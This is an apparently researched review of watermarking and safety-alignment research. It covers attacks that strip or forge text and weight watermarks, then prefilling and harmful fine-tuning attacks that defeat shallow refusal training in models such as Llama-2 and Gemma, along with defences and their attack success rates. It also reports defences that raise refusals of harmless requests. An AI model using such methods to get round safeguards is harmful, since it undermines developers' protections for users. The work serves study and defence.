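A language model can have more freedom in choosing a whole sentence than in choosing each token. *Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs* (2026) argues that this sentence-level freedom is enough for a watermark even when the task tightly constrains the answer.

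SemStamp, a sentence-level scheme, uses a separate model to convert each sentence into coordinates that represent its meaning, and divides the space of meanings into green and red regions. The language model writes candidate sentences until one falls in a green region. Swapping a word for a synonym often leaves the sentence in the same region. Rewriting a whole paragraph damages the watermark more, because it can reorder, merge or split sentences. *AliMark* (2026) handles merging and splitting by treating the watermark as a sequence of bits and searching for the best alignment with the rewritten text.

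In *SAMark*, Huo, Qu and colleagues (2026) make each sentence's mark independent of its position. They detected up to 90.2% of texts after whole paragraphs were paraphrased, at a 1% false-positive rate, and report quality competitive with unmarked text. SAMark takes more computing than the green-list scheme, because the model has to sample 47 tokens for every one it samples under that scheme. The figure is 64 for SemStamp and 100 for PMark, another sentence-level scheme.

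In *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings*, Schäfer, Pilaszewicz and Wunder (2026) keep the mark in individual tokens but give similar bonuses to words with similar meanings. In their tests, an improved version of SemStamp took about twelve times as long as their method and failed to find an acceptable sentence within 100 attempts at 2.1% of positions. The text quality of their method is competitive only at its lower strength.

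It is less clear whether marks of this kind resist an attacker who uses their location. SIR, one of the seven schemes that Cheng and colleagues attacked, adjusts the odds of each token according to the meaning of the preceding text. GPT-4o's untargeted paraphrasing succeeded against SIR 58.8% of the time, the lowest rate for any of the seven, but the targeted attack succeeded 98.8% of the time. SIR still marks individual tokens, so sentence-level schemes may do better.

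### Forgery and the number of keys

A mark that survives many edits can also make a developer appear responsible for something its model never wrote. In *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking*, Pang, Hu and colleagues (2024) made small edits that made watermarked texts inaccurate, and 94% of the edited texts still had a watermark score above 4. They conclude that a robust watermark cannot prove on its own that a text is authentic. A digital signature can prove this, but a single edit invalidates it.

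To forge the watermark more flexibly, a forger must learn which tokens it favours, and a large sample of text marked with a single key can reveal them. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore suggested having several keys and picking one at random for each text. They expected this to reduce detection power only slightly. Because the detector has to try every key, it needs a stricter threshold to avoid more false alarms. With seven keys, the threshold would rise from 4 to about 4.4. The text in the worked example, which scores 5.7, would still exceed it easily, and the version with 40 random replacements, which scores 4.5, would barely exceed it.

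Pang and colleagues found a larger cost elsewhere. In their tests on the green-list watermark, additional keys prevented forgery but made removal much easier.

| Number of keys | Forgery succeeds | Removal succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | not reported |
| 3 | 13% | 36.2% |
| More than 7 | close to 0% | more than 97% |

The biases of different keys largely cancel out on average, which hides the individual lists from a forger but also brings the service's average behaviour close to that of the unmarked model. An attacker who can query the service can exploit this without finding the mark in any particular text. Using many keys therefore blurs the lists but leaves the mark in the same high-entropy tokens. Pang and colleagues recommend limiting the number of queries, which hinders both attacks.

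*TextSeal* has two keys for a different reason. With one key, its underlying method would always give the same answer to the same prompt, so the program switches between keys at random, which makes the watermark somewhat harder to detect. Readers noticed little difference in quality. In 6,000 comparisons across five languages, they called 79% a tie, preferring the marked answer 643 times and the unmarked one 620 times. Many of these answers were short, however, averaging about 150 tokens, and the detector caught only 63% of them at a false-positive rate of one in 1,000.

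Forgery also becomes harder when the green list depends on more of the preceding tokens, because there are many more lists to learn. But editing one token can then spoil detection at several later positions. *Enhancing LLM Watermark Resilience Against Both Scrubbing and Spoofing Attacks* (Shen, Huang and Wan, 2025) measured both effects on a variant of the green-list scheme. Widening the window of preceding tokens from three to six reduced successful forgery from 98% to 13% on one set of prompts. It also reduced detection of heavily paraphrased Wikipedia text from 21% to 10%, at a 1% false positive rate.

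Their own scheme, SEEK, is designed to resist both attacks. Several tokens in the window can each supply the information the detector needs, so only one of them has to survive. This is real spreading rather than blurring. The simplest way to achieve it allowed too few different green lists and made the text worse. SEEK avoids this by dividing the vocabulary into parts with separate lists, and its text quality is comparable to that of the ordinary green-list scheme.

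With a window of six tokens, forgery succeeded 7% to 18% of the time against SEEK, depending on the prompts, and 10% to 31% of the time against the ordinary scheme with the same window. The benefit against removal was larger. After the heaviest paraphrasing, the detector still recognised 37% to 53% of SEEK's texts, but only 10% to 15% of the ordinary scheme's. Spreading the mark helped considerably, but paraphrasing still removed it from about half or more of the texts, even though the paraphraser had no information about where it was.

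## Ownership marks in a network's weights

An ownership mark is a short message in a network's weights that the owner can read with a secret key. It can help a developer who finds a copy of their model in someone else's product, where a text watermark, which identifies what a model wrote, is little help. Reading the mark requires access to the weights, so it is mainly useful late in a dispute. *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation* (Yan, Pan and colleagues, 2023) describes an owner who first gathers evidence by querying the suspect model and then gets its weights through law enforcement.

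Networks often have room for such a message because they have far more weights than their task needs, as Li, Wang and Barni (2021) explain in *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques*. Many different settings of the weights work about equally well, so the owner can choose one that also contains the message.

### A message in one layer

In *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Uchida, Nagai and colleagues proposed the first scheme of this kind and tested it on a small image classifier. The layer they marked has 64 filters, each a set of 576 weights that responds to some visual pattern. The order of the filters doesn't affect what the network can compute, so the researchers averaged the corresponding weights across all 64 filters, which gave 576 averages, w₁ to w₅₇₆.

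The secret key is a table of numbers, X, with one row for each bit of the message. To read bit j, the owner multiplies each average by the matching number in row j and adds up the results:

Σᵢ Xⱼᵢwᵢ.

The bit is 1 if this total is zero or more, and 0 if it is negative. For example, with three averages of 0.2, −0.1 and 0.3 and a key row of 1, −2 and −0.5, the total is 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.15 = 0.25, so the bit is 1.

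The owner writes the message during training, by adding a second term to the quantity that training minimises:

E = E₀ + λE_R, where E_R = −Σⱼ [bⱼ log yⱼ + (1 − bⱼ) log(1 − yⱼ)].

Here E₀ measures the network's errors on its ordinary task, bⱼ is the bit the owner wants, and yⱼ is the total for that bit after a standard function maps it to between 0 and 1. E_R is large when totals have the wrong sign, and λ sets how much E_R counts.

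One layer is enough because a 256-bit message requires only 256 totals with the right signs, and training can adjust 576 averages to produce them. The rest of the network can also adapt to the change. The marked classifier got 7.97% of test images wrong, and an unmarked one got 8.04% wrong. But a layer has limited capacity. Putting a 2,048-bit message in a layer with 1,152 averages raised the error to 8.93%, while the error was 7.75% with the same message in a layer with 2,304 averages.

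Marking a finished network reduced its accuracy much more. Uchida and colleagues tried changing the weights as little as possible, without regard to the network's task. The error was 10.57% at the first setting that made every bit of the mark readable.

### Spreading made the mark less conspicuous

They also compared three kinds of key, which differ in how many averages carry each bit.

| Key | What carries each bit | Test error | Visible effect on the layer's weights |
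|---|---|---|---|
| No mark | | 8.04% | |
| Direct | One average | 8.21% | Many weights become large |
| Difference | The gap between two averages | 8.37% | Most weights move up or down |
| Random | All 576 averages | 7.97% | No obvious change |

The differences in test error could be due to chance, but the effects on the weights are too large for that. Suppose the owner wants to raise all 256 totals by 1. With a direct key, 256 of the averages must each change by 1. With a random key, every average contributes to every total, and the smallest sufficient change moves each of the 576 averages by only about 0.04.

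The mark that disturbed the weights least was spread most widely within its layer. This counts against the idea that keeping a safeguard's changes to the weights small makes it concentrated. The mark was in a single layer only because its designers put it there.

### How the mark shows

Uchida and colleagues compared histograms of the weights and judged the random version inconspicuous. Two years later, Wang and Kerschbaum showed in *Attacks on Digital Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) that the scheme changes the distribution of the weights enough to reveal that a mark is present and how long it is. They used this information to remove the mark by overwriting it with another.

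With a random key, the message's length would probably show because writing the message adds to the variance of the weights (how widely their values are scattered), and longer messages add more. In the simplified calculation above, going from 128 to 256 bits multiplies the added variance by about 2.8.

Overwriting can damage a mark without anyone first locating it. When Uchida and colleagues added a second 256-bit mark, it corrupted 30.9% of the original bits in the layer with 576 averages, where 50% would mean that nothing was left. The figure was 8.6% with 1,152 averages and 0.4% with 2,304. The original mark survived better in layers with more spare room, even though it was no better hidden there.

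A histogram is a poor test of whether a mark is hidden. In *RIGA*, Wang and Kerschbaum (2021) trained 1,024 marked and 1,024 unmarked networks for each of several schemes, then trained a detector to tell them apart by their weights. Its accuracy rose above 95% on a digit-recognition network. One scheme, DeepSigns, stores its message in the activity that secret inputs produce inside the network. It changed the weights least and was the hardest to detect, but the detector was still right more than 90% of the time.

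### Making marked weights look ordinary

RIGA, the scheme that Wang and Kerschbaum propose, makes this trace harder to detect. While the marked network trains, a second network tries to distinguish its weights from those of 500 unmarked networks. The marked network gets a penalty whenever the second network can identify it, which pushes its weights towards values typical of unmarked networks. The same technique works with the older schemes. With it, the detector's accuracy rarely exceeded 60%, when guessing would give 50%. The detector had trained on examples with hidden marks, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain its poor performance.

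The detector is also unrealistically strong, as Wang and Kerschbaum acknowledge, since an attacker who can train 2,000 networks of the same design has little need to steal one.

RIGA's marks are hard to remove for reasons other than blurring. The mark stays in one layer, and in the overwriting tests every bit remained readable even though the attacker knew which layer it was and had the original training data. Wang and Kerschbaum attribute this to the key, which is a small neural network instead of a table of numbers, so a randomly chosen key is very unlikely to resemble it. The message is also well spread within the layer. In two of the three networks they tested, almost every bit survived the deletion of more than 95% of the layer's weights, even when the largest were deleted first. Aggressive fine-tuning damaged the mark in the digit-recognition network only when accuracy had fallen to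 about 10%, which is no better than guessing.

### Spreading the mark with a secret key

Other designers use a key to choose which weights carry the message. *Robust DNN Watermarking via Fixed Embedding Weights with Optimized Distribution* (Tondi, Costanzo and Barni, 2022) applies spread-spectrum watermarking, a method that hides a mark in a picture by making many tiny changes to it. The scheme sets the chosen weights before training and holds them fixed while the rest of the network learns. Their values come from a distribution that closely matches that of ordinary weights, so the scheme spreads the message over many weights and also makes those weights harder to pick out.

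Tondi and colleagues tested spreading each bit over more weights and spreading the message over more layers. Using more weights per bit reduced the errors caused by retraining. With one weight per bit, retraining a network for a different task garbled 16.8% of a 256-bit message. This fell to 1.2% with 12 weights per bit and to about 1% with 18. Placing the 18 weights per bit in two layers instead of one removed the remaining errors, but across all their experiments they found no significant advantage in using more layers, as long as no layer became too full.

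The mark also takes up many weights. A 1,024-bit message with 18 weights per bit occupied between a third and 70% of the weights in four layers, and the network's error rose from 0.55% to 4.4%. Tondi and colleagues left for later work the case of attackers who know about the mark and try to overwrite it.

An earlier scheme, by Feng and Zhang (2020), also uses a key to spread the message over several layers. According to *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* (Yao, Song and Jin, 2025), the scheme resists overwriting but not forgery. A forger leaves the weights unchanged and searches for a different key that extracts another name from them. In the paper's tests, forgery succeeded every time against the original scheme by Uchida and colleagues.

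NeuralMark, Yao and colleagues' scheme, derives the message from the key with a hash function, so any change to the key produces an unrelated message. A forger therefore can't adjust a key gradually towards the desired result, and forged messages matched only about half of the bits, as expected by chance. The message also determines which weights carry it. The program goes through the layer four times, discarding about half of the remaining weights each time, which leaves about a sixteenth. An attacker who overwrites the layer with a different key will therefore mostly choose other weights. All of NeuralMark's bits survived even when the attacker's mark had 1,000 times the original's strength in training, while only 54% of the older scheme's bits did, which is close to chance.

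Yao and colleagues also tested whether knowing the marked layer helps an attacker. They retrained networks for a new task, changing either all the weights or only those in the marked layer and the output layer. Retraining all the weights left 97% of the older scheme's bits correct and gave 72% accuracy on the new task. Retraining only the two layers left 70% of the bits correct, below the 88% they require as proof of ownership, but the network was much less accurate, at 50%. An unmarked network retrained the same way did equally badly. On an easier task, retraining only the two layers left 86% of the bits correct and gave 89% accuracy, compared with 93% when all the weights were retrained. NeuralMark kept every bit in all of these tests.

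Hiding the mark's location can conflict with spreading the mark widely, because more rounds of discarding make the chosen weights harder to guess but leave fewer of them to carry the message. Under a severe overwriting attack, 92% of NeuralMark's bits survived with four rounds, 95% with six and 90% with eight. NeuralMark's secrecy is less certain than its robustness, because Yao and colleagues support the claim of secrecy by comparing histograms, and that kind of evidence was misleading for the first scheme.

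In *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) put the mark in the embedding layer, which stores a row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Changing the rows for rare tokens would affect the model least, but an attacker could cut out those rows, so they choose rows at random. The sender in the steganography game has the same reason not to rely on the least noticeable position.

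Their scheme can also give every customer a different mark. Customers could then find the marked rows by comparing their copies, so Guo and colleagues add noise to the other rows. This is blurring, because the noise hides the mark's location without carrying any of the mark.

### Rearranging the network

An attacker may be able to disable the mark without finding it. Networks with different structures and weights can compute exactly the same function, but an owner's key works only if particular weights are in particular places. Uchida and colleagues warned in 2017 that restructuring a network might make their mark impossible to detect.

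Yan and colleagues tested this on nine published schemes, including DeepSigns, RIGA and the first scheme. They restructured the marked networks without changing any outputs, and verification fell to the level of chance. The attack required no training, data or knowledge of the mark. Even when a defender who understood the attack stripped out the added parts, more than 50% of the mark's bits were still wrong for all nine schemes, because the remaining weights no longer had their original scale.

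The defender could recover the mark if they had the original marked model for comparison. An owner will usually have kept the original, so the attack is less decisive in a real dispute. Guo and colleagues build this comparison into their scheme, using the original weights to put a suspect model's rows back in order. They also base the mark on quantities that stay the same under several kinds of rearrangement. They report that, in tests on models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, the mark survived reordering, rescaling and some other transformations of the weights.

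The table summarises the reported results for five schemes.

| Scheme | Overwriting | Fine-tuning | Pruning (deleting weights) | Forgery | Restructuring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uchida and colleagues | Fails | Mixed results | Survives | Fails | Fails |
| Wang and Kerschbaum (RIGA) | Survives | Survives | Survives | Not reported | Fails |
| Tondi and colleagues | Not tested | Survives | Survives | Not reported | Not reported |
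| Yao and colleagues (NeuralMark) | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives | Not reported |
| Guo and colleagues | Not reported | Survives | Survives | Not reported | Survives several kinds |

"Survives" means that the mark outlasted any attack that left the network useful. The first scheme's results under fine-tuning are mixed. Uchida and colleagues found no errors afterwards, but Tondi and colleagues, using a different network, found 6% to 9% of the bits wrong even in a short message. In December 2025, *Watermarks for Embeddings-as-a-Service Large Language Models* still listed restructuring as an attack on marks of this kind. It also called pruning an effective attack, which is hard to reconcile with the tests in the table.

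Restructuring works because the network's outputs don't depend on the mark, which is also why the mark reduces accuracy so little. Wang and Kerschbaum point out that if a thief trains a new network to imitate the stolen one's outputs, such a mark cannot carry over to the copy, however widely the owner has spread it. Imitation requires computing power and many queries, so it can be impractical when those are limited.

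## Safety training that changes only the first words of an answer

An ownership mark can be stored in weights that barely affect a network's outputs, but refusal training has to change what a model writes when someone asks for something dangerous. It may not have to change many words, though. If an answer begins "I cannot", the rest will usually be a refusal too, even when the model has had no safety training.

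In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that the safety training of two popular open-weight models had mostly changed the first few tokens of their answers. They called this shallow safety alignment, where "alignment" means training a model to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. They argued that this shallowness explains why several apparently unrelated attacks work.

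### A refusal in the first few words

Qi and colleagues tested models on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful requests, and had GPT-4 judge whether the answers were harmful. The safety-trained version of Meta's Llama-2-7B began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and that of Google's Gemma-7B began 96.7% with "I am unable". The researchers then gave the base models openings like these and had them write the rest.

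| Opening supplied to the base model | Harmful answers, Llama-2-7B | Harmful answers, Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The safety-trained models, with no opening supplied, gave harmful answers to 0% and 2.1% of the requests. Supplying five words of apology as the opening therefore made the base models about as safe as the trained ones on this test.

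To test whether safety training uses this shortcut, Qi and colleagues collected a harmful answer to each request. At each token position, they calculated the KL divergence between the trained and base models' next-token distributions, given the request and the harmful answer so far. The divergence was much higher in the first few tokens than later, so once a harmful answer was under way, the trained model continued it roughly as the base model would have.

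In an extreme case, training could reduce the probability of a harmful answer's first token to zero and leave the probabilities of the later tokens unchanged. The probability of the whole answer would then be zero, and the model would pass any test that consists only of questions. But if someone supplied that first token, the model would write the rest.

### Why training settles on the opening

Qi and colleagues point out that ordinary safety training never shows the model how to recover from a harmful opening. When people write example answers, they don't begin with dangerous instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the reward depends on answers the model produces. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so training cannot penalise what would follow.

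Limiting how much training changes the model also concentrates the change in an answer's first words, as a simplified calculation shows. If all the requests are alike, the base Llama model answers each one safely with probability 31.4%. The smallest change that makes every answer safe removes the unsafe answers and keeps the safe ones in their existing proportions. Its KL divergence from the base model is log₂(1/0.314) = 1.67 bits. But after the opening "I apologize, but I cannot", the base model continues safely 97.9% of the time. Making the rest of that answer certain to be safe takes only log₂(1/0.979) = 0.03 bits, so almost all of the change comes before the answer's safety is settled.

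This supports the idea that keeping the divergence small makes a safeguard concentrated, but only for answers the trained model writes, because the divergence gives no weight to answers that never occur. Changing what the model does after a harmful opening would therefore not increase the divergence. That behaviour seems to stay the same because nothing in training rewards changing it, not because the change would reduce quality.

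*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains mathematically why training on a complete refusal still changes mainly its beginning. If the model gives a token in the training example probability p, the training signal on that token's score is proportional to 1 − p. Suppose "I" has a probability of 2% at the start of the answer, and "request" has a probability of 95% after "I cannot fulfil your". The signals are then proportional to 0.98 and 0.05. Training changes little after the opening because the model can already finish a refusal once it has started one.

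Their theorem extends this reasoning over many training steps. If the base model gives every later token a probability above 1 − ε, the sensitivity of those later predictions to changes in the weights is at most proportional to √(2ε). If the steps are small enough, training leaves the later predictions almost unchanged. Real models don't meet the condition very well. Lyu and colleagues found that the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off at around 0.5. With ε = 0.5 the bound no longer restricts anything, so the theorem describes a tendency and doesn't prove that real safety training must be shallow.

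*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) emphasises a token's position rather than its predictability. It argues that early tokens get a stronger training signal because they influence every later prediction, while the signal from later tokens becomes diluted in long contexts. Position and predictability may both contribute.

Neither effect makes concentration inevitable. *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (2025) describes SEA, a method that improves a whole response over several rounds while the model is running. The KL divergence between the original and improved responses was spread over all positions, at around 5 for most and close to 8 for later ones. However, SEA is an extra step when the model is used, so someone with their own copy of the model can skip it.

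### What happens when the opening changes

Qi and colleagues gave the safety-trained Llama model the first tokens of each harmful answer and had it continue from there, which researchers call a prefilling attack. The rate of harmful output rose from near zero to 42.1% with five tokens supplied, 51.5% with ten and 57.0% with forty.

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can write the first words of its answer and have the model continue from there, without changing any weights. Some hosted services have allowed this too. Qi and colleagues noted in 2024 that Anthropic let customers supply the beginning of an answer from its Claude models, to make them easier to steer. An attacker who can only send requests has to influence the opening indirectly, for example by searching for wording that makes the model likely to start by complying.

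When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama model on a small set of harmful examples, the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The training signal was strongest on the first few tokens, and the model's predictions changed most there. The ordinary training procedure treated all tokens alike, so it weakened the most important part of the safeguard without anyone having to identify that part.

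Even harmless training data can have this effect. Safety-trained models often begin helpful answers with a stock phrase such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while examples for a specialised task usually start with the answer. This mismatch produces large changes at the first tokens, which Qi and colleagues suggest also accidentally disturb refusals. In one test, a model trained to summarise conversations gave harmful answers to 22.1% of harmful requests after ten steps, and to only slightly more, 25.5%, after more than 600.

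### Training on answers that begin badly

The first remedy Qi and colleagues propose is to train the model to refuse even after it has started a harmful answer. Each example shows the model a harmful request and the first k tokens of a harmful answer, and the model learns to continue with a refusal. Half of the time k is zero, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it is a random number from 1 to 100. When k is above zero, the text reads oddly, because a dangerous first step suddenly gives way to "I cannot fulfill your request".

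Training minimises

0.2 × E[−log P(r | x, first k tokens of h)] + 0.8 × E[−log P(y′ | x′)],

where P is the model's probability and E is an average over examples. The second term covers harmless requests x′ with the model's own earlier answers y′, so that the model stays useful. Qi and colleagues used only 256 harmful requests and started from the Llama model that already had safety training.

| Attack on HEx-PHI requests | Success before | Success after recovery training |
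|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens fixed | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens fixed | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised wording of the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Many random samples, worst one counted | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The KL divergence from the base model also became much larger at later positions. On a standard helpfulness comparison, the share of answers that a judge preferred to an older model's fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. Spreading the safeguard over more tokens therefore reduced helpfulness only slightly, at least for this model, which fits the argument that training had not changed the later positions because it lacked examples.

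The improvement also seems to come from the recovery training, not just from extra practice at refusing. When Lyu and colleagues trained the same Llama model further on ordinary refusals, attacks that fixed the first 25 to 100 tokens of the answer still succeeded 75% to 84% of the time.

Recovery training was less effective against deliberate fine-tuning. Training on harmful examples raised the attack success rate to 55.2% for the recovery-trained model and 88.9% for the original. Recovery training worked better against accidental damage. After training on the summarising task, the recovery-trained model gave harmful answers to 2.1% of requests, compared with 23.4% for the original.

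### Guarding the first five tokens

The second remedy is a different way of fine-tuning a model that already refuses. For each token in a training example, let r be the ratio of its probability under the new model to its probability under the original. The loss for the example is

Σₜ (2/βₜ) · log(1 + rₜ^(−βₜ)),

where βₜ sets how strongly training protects position t. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this multiplies the training signal at each token by 2/(1 + rₜ^βₜ). The factor is 1 at the start, when the two models are the same, and shrinks as a token becomes more likely than it was originally. Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four, and 0.1 for all the others.

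| Position in the answer | β | Signal left when a token is 10 times likelier | Signal left when it is 100 times likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.5 | 48% | 18% |
| Tokens 2 to 5 | 2 | 2% | 0.02% |
| Later tokens | 0.1 | 89% | 77% |

A few tokens into the answer, training soon loses nearly all its ability to make unlikely words likely. Later in the answer, training works almost normally, so the model can still learn a new task.

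Qi and colleagues also tried protecting every position equally. The table shows the results for the Llama model. The last column comes from separate training on school mathematics problems, and the model's accuracy before that training was 25.5%.

| Fine-tuning method | Attack success after harmful examples | Attack success after planting a backdoor | Accuracy after mathematics training |
|---|---|---|---|
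| Ordinary | 88.9% | 90.9% | 41.7% |
| First five tokens protected | 4.6% | 10.9% | 37.4% |
| All tokens, β = 0.1 | 86.2% | 74.4% | 39.4% |
| All tokens, β = 0.5 | 7.2% | 24.3% | 34.8% |
| All tokens, β = 2 | 0.5% | 1.4% | 2.1% |

The methods in the second and third rows differ only in how they treat the first five tokens, yet the attack success rate after training on harmful examples is 4.6% for one and 86.2% for the other. This is good evidence that fine-tuning removes refusals mainly by changing the opening of the answer. Strongly protecting every token was even safer but ruined the mathematics training. Moderately protecting every token came fairly close to the targeted method, so protecting the whole answer does not always interfere too much with training.

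This remedy protects the first tokens of an answer, where the safeguard is concentrated, but doesn't train the model to refuse later on. An attack that fixes the opening in advance should therefore work as well as before. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service can impose the special loss on its customers, but someone who has downloaded the weights can use the ordinary one. Even a company has to start the training gently, because the protection has no effect at the very start, when every ratio is 1. Without ten warm-up steps, the attack success rate after fine-tuning on harmful examples was 29.1% instead of 4.6%.

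### Harm later in the answer

Recovery training extends the safeguard only to situations that resemble its training examples. Lyu and colleagues tested what happens when harmful text appears partway through an answer that began as a refusal. They compared three kinds of additional training for the same Llama model, using 25 to 100 tokens of harmful text.

| Additional training | Attack success, harmful text at the start | Attack success, harmful text partway through a refusal |
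|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75–84% | 77–86% |
| Recovery from harmful openings | 4–21% | 18–34% |
| Recovery from harmful text at any position | 7–21% | 3–6% |

Training models to recover from harmful openings also helped them recover from harmful text at other positions, but only partly. The paper's own method, in the last row, tries harmful text at 32 positions in each example, finds the one where the model most strongly favours continuing the harm over refusing, and trains the model to recover from there. On Google's Gemma-2-9B, this method did slightly worse than ordinary recovery training when the harmful text came at the start, with attacks succeeding 14–29% of the time rather than 7–23%. Covering more positions may weaken protection at the start.

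Much longer harmful passages cause a similar problem. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested a recovery-trained version of Gemma-2-9B on answers that already contained 500 tokens of harmful text. Across four sets of requests, it refused to continue in 47% to 61% of cases, compared with at most 1.3% for the original model. Zhang and colleagues conclude that recovery training moves the point of failure later in the answer but does not remove it.

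Harmless fine-tuning can also undo the additional depth. Only 50 steps of harmless instruction training cut the recovery-trained model's refusal rate from 90% to 10% when its answer already began with 100 tokens of harmful text. Qi and colleagues had found that recovery-trained models held up well after harmless fine-tuning, but they measured responses to ordinary requests. A model can evidently still refuse at the start of an answer after losing its ability to recover later in it.

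### Stronger suppression through a curriculum

Recent work suggests that the order of the training examples matters too. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) studied direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains a model on pairs of answers. DPO makes the safe answer in each pair more likely and the unsafe one less likely, relative to a fixed reference copy of the model, with a penalty for moving too far from that copy.

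Their version, Staged-Competence, sorts the pairs by difficulty and trains on them in three stages, starting with the easiest. A pair is easy if the untrained model's own answer to the request is already closer in meaning to the safe answer than to the unsafe one. Each stage also begins with its easiest pairs and gradually adds harder ones. The model trained in one stage becomes the reference copy for the next.

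Kumar and colleagues measured depth by taking 200 unsafe answers and calculating how far training had lowered the logarithm of each token's probability. Between positions 20 and 100, the average reduction was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the curriculum. If these are natural logarithms, a typical token in this range became about 27 times less likely with standard DPO and about 8,100 times less likely with the curriculum.

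However, the curriculum roughly tripled suppression over the whole answer, so the share that fell on later tokens didn't grow. It strengthened the safeguard at nearly every position but did not move it from the opening to the rest of the answer. Updating the reference copy may help explain this, because each update lets the model move further from its starting point before the penalty holds it back.

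Stronger suppression made attacks less successful. Averaged over the three models, attacks that fixed the opening succeeded 45% of the time after standard DPO and 23% after the curriculum. The improvement is smaller than one might expect from the suppression figures. Making one particular harmful answer thousands of times less likely doesn't rule out other wordings of the same information. The training did little damage to quality. Scores on two tests of general ability changed by about three points at most, and the models refused almost no harmless requests.

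### Reading a safety signal from a few header tokens

Zhang and colleagues instead left the model's weights unchanged. Chat software surrounds each message with fixed marker tokens, and the assistant header is the group of markers just before the model's answer. During safety training, the model learns to refuse harmful requests right after this header. The researchers found that inserting the header again in the middle of a harmful answer often makes the model refuse.

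The method, Any-Depth Alignment, has two versions. In the first, the software pauses the answer at regular intervals, inserts the header into a temporary copy and lets the model write up to 20 tokens. If these contain a refusal, the user sees the refusal and the answer stops. The second version passes the header through the model without generating text and applies a linear probe, a weighted sum with a threshold, to the model's internal activity at the header's tokens.

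The probes classified conversations as harmful or harmless with more than 99.5% accuracy, and did much better at the header than at the last token of the answer. In the test with 500 tokens of harmful text, recovery training gave 47% to 61% refusals, the first version stopped 79% to 94% of answers, and the probe stopped at least 99.7%. After 1,000 steps of harmless fine-tuning, the probe still caught more than 99% of harmful answers. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, it caught about 90% in Gemma-2.

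This safeguard again depends on a few tokens, which other researchers have warned against. In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong and colleagues (2025) argue that models responding to harmful requests depend too heavily on information gathered in the template region, the fixed text between a request and its answer, which includes the header. They link this dependence to successful attacks and urge developers to make safety rely less on that region.

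Any-Depth Alignment avoids part of this weakness because it checks repeatedly, so an attacker who gets past the first few words still faces later checks. Zhang and colleagues found that the model's internal activity doesn't separate harmful from harmless conversations well immediately after a request. The separation at the header improves as the answer grows and there is more harmful text to detect. But all the checks use the same few tokens and the same probe, so a way of writing that misleads one of them could mislead them all.

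The probe reduced the success of four known attacks on Gemma-2 from more than 50% to about 2%. But researchers had developed those attacks before this defence existed, and an attacker who knew about the probe could look for harmful answers it misses.

Like Stable Diffusion's watermark, the check is in the software around the model, so someone who has the weights can leave it out. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend the method for services whose operators control the software. Customers of those services can't remove the check, even if its location is public.

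The probe adds little delay and few false alarms. Each use takes about 25 milliseconds, whatever the length of the answer, while a separate safety model would need nearly half a second to check 10,000 tokens. The probe flagged 0.4% of the harmless questions in XSTest, a test with many innocent requests that use alarming words, such as how to kill a computer process. Gemma-2 refused 14% of these harmless questions on its own, and the probe doesn't reduce those refusals.

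### Concentrating safety on purpose

In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) accept that a short passage can determine the rest of an answer, and they make that passage an explicit safety decision. Their model writes an assessment of the user's intent, then the word COMPLY or REFUSE, and then its reply. Reinforcement learning rewards it for choosing the right word at the end of a conversation. Half of the training conversations are harmful and half are harmless, so a simple rule can check the choice.

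The method targets attacks that spread a harmful request over several messages. Across five tests, the share of safe replies rose from 59.9% to 90.4% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 46.1% to 93.4% for Qwen3-8B. The effect of training extended across the assessment, peaked near the decision and then faded.

Ma and colleagues say that this removes the single point of attack that shallow alignment creates. Their experiments suggest that it mostly moves that point to the decision. Overwriting the decision could make the reply more or less safe, and forcing REFUSE always produced a safe reply, even before training. Training also made the replies more resistant, so the decision isn't the only protection. But when they trained a version with the assessment and no decision, safety fell on every test, and against attacks written by people it fell below that of the original model. Someone who controls the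 model's text could presumably change the decision, just as they can set the opening words of an ordinary answer. The tests replayed attacks prepared in advance, and Ma and colleagues list attackers who adapt to the defence as an open problem.

This safeguard is concentrated and left general ability about the same, but it made both models refuse many more harmless requests. Llama's refusals of harmless XSTest questions rose from 10.0% to 20.4%, and its refusals on a second test of this kind rose from 30.0% to 54.4%. Qwen's rose from 7.2% to 26.4% and from 15.6% to 56.8%. The concentration may not be the cause, because X-Boundary, a defence that separates harmful from harmless requests in the model's internal activity, also raised Llama's refusals, to 16.8% and 50.3%, when Ma and colleagues trained it on the same conversations.

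## Refusal carried by a single direction

A chatbot's internal activity must differ depending on whether it is about to write "I cannot" or "Sure". Arditi, Obeso and colleagues found in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) that much of this difference lies along one direction in the residual stream. A safeguard that depends on one direction is extremely concentrated, at least when described in terms of directions rather than neurons.

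### Estimating and testing the direction

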